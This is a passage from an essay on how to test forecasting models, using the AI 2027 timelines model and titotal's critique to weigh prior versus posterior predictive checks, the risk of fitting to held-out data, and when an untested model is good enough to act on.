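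In practice, forecasters rarely make this choice so deliberately. Lifland wrote that he had tried not to tune the model to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. A forecaster can also fit a model to the record by choosing among several curves or leaving out data points that fit poorly.

Splitting the record helps only if the forecaster does not revise the model again after checking it against the held-out data. Oreskes and colleagues describe hydrologists who adjust a model to the first half of their data and then "verify" it on the second half. The second comparison usually goes badly, so they adjust the model again, which makes the second half part of the fitting data. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) write in *Statistical Workflow* that a modeller who expands a model every time it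 misfits, until it fits, rules out data patterns that were unlikely but legitimate. For example, if AI progress was unusually fast for two years by chance, the expanded model will include that speed-up as a lasting change.

### Why unfitted models need the prior check

Statisticians who dislike posterior predictive checks often object that the checks use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. Gelman (2010) rejects this objection because the analysis conditions on the data only once. He concedes that models often pass such checks, but doesn't mind because he never treats a pass as grounds for accepting the model. A pass may show only that the model fits some feature of the data automatically, as a normal distribution fits the average.

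Gelman's example shows how far the prior and posterior checks can disagree. An unknown quantity has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Someone measures it once, with an error of standard deviation 1, and gets 500. Under the prior, the chance of a result at least that high is about 3 in 10 million, so the model badly fails the prior check. After fitting, the estimate is 499.95 and a repeat measurement would have a 49 percent chance of exceeding 500, so the model easily passes the posterior check. Gelman prefers the posterior check here, because any prior standard deviation from 50 to 5,000 would have led to practically the same estimate.

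A judgment-based forecast uses draws from the prior, with no data to correct them. 95 percent of those draws lie between −196 and 196, so the failed prior check correctly indicates that nearly all of them are wrong.

A reader of the 2010 post asked whether changing a model because of a misfit counts the data twice. It does. In *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, Gelman effectively replies that he thinks correcting for such changes would make little difference in his own applied work, since real research keeps bringing in new experiments, new data and outside validation. That is reasonable for opinion polls or drug trials. But someone forecasting AGI gets a few new data points a year and can't run the experiment again, so the choices made while looking at the old data matter much more.

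A forecaster can always compare priors with data to look for mistakes, because a failed check is evidence of a mistake however the inputs were chosen. The forecaster can also use the historical record to set the inputs, as long as they call this fitting. But the comparison supports the forecast only if it uses data that played no part in choosing the inputs, such as data from the months since publication, or past spending if the inputs came from time horizons.

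### Is an untested model better than none?

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with titotal that more testing against data would be good, but said it wasn't feasible for a model that included every factor they considered important. They defended the AI 2027 model as the "least bad" available. Publishing it showed readers where the forecast came from and gave other people something to criticise and improve. Kokotajlo also moved his own expected date to 2028, largely because of the model.

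titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection is to presenting them as rigorous research and to people basing life decisions on them. In physics, titotal writes, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. A commenter added that being the least bad forecast is a poor defence, because nobody should grade rigour on a curve. Another saw the model as a check that the forecasters' wider views did not contradict known trends, and thought nobody should read it as the source of those views.

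The case for transparency is sound, and the critique is the best evidence for it, since titotal could find faults in the model only because the forecasters had published the code. But readers benefit only if they can tell which parts rest on data. Lifland conceded that the write-up did not say prominently how much depended on judgment. He had hesitated to add a disclaimer because it might lead people outside his circle to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. That risk is a weak reason to omit the disclaimer, though it is a reason to word it carefully.

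Someone who works on AI governance replied in defense of acting on flawed models, arguing that ignoring the forecast is also a bet on an unstated model in which life goes on as usual. titotal had recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, but such plans may not exist. A person who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into government, while one who expects it in thirty years would do better to build up expertise first. Being unprepared for an early arrival could also be far worse than preparing for one that never comes.

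How good the model has to be depends on the decision. If preparing costs c and avoids a loss of L when AI arrives early, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of early arrival exceeds c/L. Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent after the corrections described earlier. Preparing makes sense at either figure if the loss is ten times the cost, because the threshold is then 10 percent, and a much cruder argument for taking early arrival seriously would have led to the same choice. If the loss is only two and a half times the cost, the threshold is 40 percent, and the corrections change the decision from preparing to not preparing.

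Millner and McDermott make a similar distinction in climate policy. They consider untested models useful for exploring how assumptions affect results, but set a higher standard for models that supply numbers for policy. Where no test is possible, they recommend basing decisions on several plausible models with different structures. For time horizons, that would mean showing a policymaker both of titotal's curves, one with a horizon of six months in 2030 and the other with an infinite one.
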